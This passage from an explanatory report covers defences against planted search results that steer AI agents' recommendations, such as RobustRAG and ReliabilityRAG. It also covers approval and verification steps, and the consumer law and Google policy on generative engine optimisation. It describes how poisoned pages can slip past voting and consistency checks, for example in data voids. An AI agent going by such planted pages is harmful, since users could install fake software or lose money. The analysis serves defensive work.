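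Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach as RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. The simplest way to combine the separate answers is a vote. Suppose an agent gets ten search results about password managers, and nine recommend a well-known product while one recommends a rival. A manipulator then replaces three of the nine with pages promoting a fake. The model reads each page separately, and the well-known product still wins, with six votes to the fake's three and the rival's one. Making the fake pages more persuasive wouldn't change the result, because each page counts as only one vote.

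The margin needed for this protection is easy to work out. Let *a* be the number of clean results that support the right answer, *b* the number that support its strongest competitor, and *k* the number of results the manipulator can replace. In the worst case, every planted page removes a vote from the right answer and adds one to the competitor. The right answer still wins if

*a* − *k* > *b* + *k*, or *a* − *b* > 2*k*

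With three planted pages, the right answer needs a lead of more than six, and in the example it had a lead of eight. If only six of the ten clean pages had recommended the well-known product and the other four had each recommended something different, three planted pages could have produced a three-three tie between the well-known product and the fake.

Most answers are sentences, which are hard to count as votes, so RobustRAG has two methods for combining text. The first counts keywords:

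1. The model answers the question from each page separately, or says that the page doesn't contain the answer.
2. A program extracts the important words and phrases from these answers.
3. It counts how many answers contain each one, and discards those below a threshold.
4. The model writes the final answer from the question and the surviving keywords, without seeing the pages again.

In the example with six, three and one votes, a threshold of four removes both the fake and the rival. A threshold of three lets the fake through, so the developer has to set the threshold above the number of planted pages they expect.

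The second method combines the model's predictions one word at a time. For each word, the model produces a set of probabilities from each page, and the program adds them up. If one word is clearly ahead, the program uses it. If not, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any search results. With ten pages, a single planted page can shift the average probability of any word by at most 0.1.

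For some questions, RobustRAG provides a mathematical guarantee that the quality of the answer will stay above a chosen level, whatever the attacker writes and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The guarantee holds only up to a fixed number of planted passages, and it has to be proved separately for each question.

The method reduces accuracy in two ways. Some answers depend on combining facts from several pages, such as a price on one and a discount on another, and a model that reads one page at a time can't connect them. The threshold also discards true information that few pages mention. If only one reviewer has noticed that a password manager leaked its customers' data last week, a threshold of four removes the warning. The method also takes more processing, since ten results require ten separate readings and a final answer instead of one pass.

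*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these problems. The system also answers from each document separately, but it then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which takes 45 comparisons for ten documents, and looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. The model can then read those documents together and combine facts from several of them. The paper reports better results on long answers, where earlier defences of this kind had struggled.

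If two groups are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues reason that search engines have spent decades making high positions hard to fake. Any weakness in the ranking therefore also weakens the defence. When there are too many documents to find the best group in a reasonable time, the system draws random samples that favour the more reliable documents and compares the answers from those samples.

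Both defences work better for questions with one right answer than for requests for recommendations, which are what most commercial manipulators want to influence. If a user asks whether a particular password manager passed an audit, and seven genuine pages agree while three planted pages contradict them, the genuine group wins. But if the user asks for some good password managers, a page recommending a fake one needn't contradict a page recommending a real one. All ten pages may then be compatible, and the planted ones survive.

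### When every result is planted

Now suppose that all ten results are planted. Each page, read alone, recommends the fake password manager, so the fake gets ten votes out of ten and passes any threshold. No two pages contradict each other, so they also form the largest consistent group. Neither guarantee applies, because both assume that the manipulator controls only a limited number of results.

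This can happen in a data void. An AI agent can also reach one on its own if it finds a fake product in its first search and then searches for it by name, as in Ye and colleagues' simulated network. A guarantee about the results of the first search doesn't cover the results of the second.

The defences applied when pages are indexed and when the agent reads them therefore depend on each other. If each of ten results had an independent 5% chance of being planted, more than three would be planted in only about one in a thousand searches. At 20%, this would happen in 12% of searches. The real risk varies more between searches, because a manipulator who gets one page into the results for an obscure question can often get several in. Better voting among the results can't fix this. The agent has to detect when it has no source outside that group of pages, and report it.

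### Before the agent pays or installs

At the last stage, the agent can ask the user to approve an action or recheck the product on its own. A request for approval helps most when it contains something the user can judge. The user could decide better if, instead of only asking "Install this password manager?", the request included the company's name, the exact download address, the main sources and the fact that the agent had never encountered the product before this search. Users may stop reading the requests if the agent asks about every trivial step.

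Independent verification can catch errors the user can't see. For the fake password manager, the agent could look for the audit report on the auditor's own website, using an address it already trusts, not a link on the product's page. It could also look up the company in an official register and check the program's digital signature. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the holder is honest.

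Whether a check is worth making depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that a recommendation is planted, *d* the chance that a check exposes it, and *L* the loss if it doesn't, checking is worthwhile when

*p* · *d* · *L* > the cost of the check

For Gemini-3-Flash, *p* would be roughly 3% if one manipulated page in ten reached its results. If *d* is 74%, the rate at which checking changed warned agents' conclusions in Bi and colleagues' experiment, a check is worth about $44 when a stolen password would cost the user $2,000, and about $1.10 when the risk is a bad $50 dinner. An extra search costs a small fraction of either amount, though a check by a person can cost more than $50.

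These figures assume that genuine information about the product exists. If it doesn't, *d* falls towards zero and the agent has to limit *L* instead. It can use a payment method that allows refunds, or install the program in a restricted environment without access to real passwords.

### Where the law applies

Several consumer-protection laws already forbid the deceptions in this report, although none of them mentions GEO. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews. It also forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent, and restricts buying and selling fake followers. A company probably breaks this rule if it sets up an apparently neutral magazine that ranks it first, though it may not if it openly ranks itself first on its own blog.

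The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair. They include displaying a quality mark without permission, falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product, and posing as a consumer. Inventing a security audit could count as a false claim of approval, and a seller who plants a forum comment could be posing as a consumer. Britain has a similar list in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the country's competition regulator has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

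China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids false publicity and helping another business mislead customers with fake reviews. It also forbids spreading false information that damages a competitor's reputation, which some of the GEO services in the Chinese television investigation offered to do.

It is unclear how readily regulators will apply these laws to GEO services. A regulator must find out who published a page and who paid for it, and a $14 order placed through an anonymous seller leaves little to investigate. Claims shown only to machines are also difficult to regulate, because consumer law usually concerns what a company tells people. A court could reasonably hold that a company misleads a customer when it feeds false claims to the customer's agent, but the customer would need a copy of the page to prove it.

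In Europe, the law has also limited what a search company can do. After discussions with the European Commission, Google changed how it applies its policy on site reputation abuse in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that from 30 August, manual actions under this policy no longer affect results for users there. Google may instead treat the affected section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Google objected that too broad a reading of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law for the largest platforms, could prevent it from dealing with real threats.

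The European arrangement may be fairer, because it removes the borrowed reputation that prompted the policy without adding a penalty. But Google says the change is neither automatic nor immediate, so a planted section could keep some of its host's advantage for a while.

### The site owners' objection

Many site owners say they are doing nothing wrong and can't tell where the limits are. They have a good case on the first point, because Google publishes a guide to optimising websites for its AI features, and a business that puts its prices in plain text or documents its product properly improves an agent's answer.

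The complaint about vagueness is strongest for pages that fall between the clear cases, as most real pages will. Several of Google's rules depend on a site's main purpose, which an outsider can't observe, and the policy also lets Google act against any type of spam it detects. When Google's reviewers assess outside content on an established site, they consider presentation, quality, authorship and copying, but no single factor is necessary or sufficient. Google says it is unlikely to act, for example, against a newspaper's coupon section that the editors select and take responsibility for, even if a partner supplies the coupons. Outside the EEA, it is likely to act against an unsigned article on a business publication's site that promotes cannabis-oil sellers, was copied from a marketplace and doesn't appear in the site's menus.

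Google has also confused some consultants about its rules. On 19 November 2026, its marketing account told companies to stop publishing the "Top 10" list, and these consultants took the post as a warning about lists in which companies rank themselves first. Search Engine Journal's *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* explains that the article behind the post was about generic advice. Neither that article nor Google's guide to AI search mentions self-promotional lists, so companies can't learn from the guide whether Google permits one of the most common GEO tactics.

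Google has a practical reason to keep its rules vague, since manipulators would stop just short of any exact limit it published. More information helps manipulators as well as honest site owners. In November, Google began giving site owners data on clicks from its AI features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Honest shops can use these data to see which pages serve their customers, but manipulators can also use them to see which planted pages work.

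Google can explain its decisions without revealing how it detects spam. Site owners in the EEA now get faster replies to appeals, with more detailed reasons, and eligible owners can take disputes to mediation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reports that in late November Google gave advance notice of a core update for the first time and opened a public page with its ranking information, notice periods and ways to give feedback.

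The objection is much weaker for invented audits, hidden text and fake reviewers. On 1 October 2026, Google told publishers that it is "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand for accuracy before publishing it, but it was already clear that a company shouldn't advertise a security audit that never happened.
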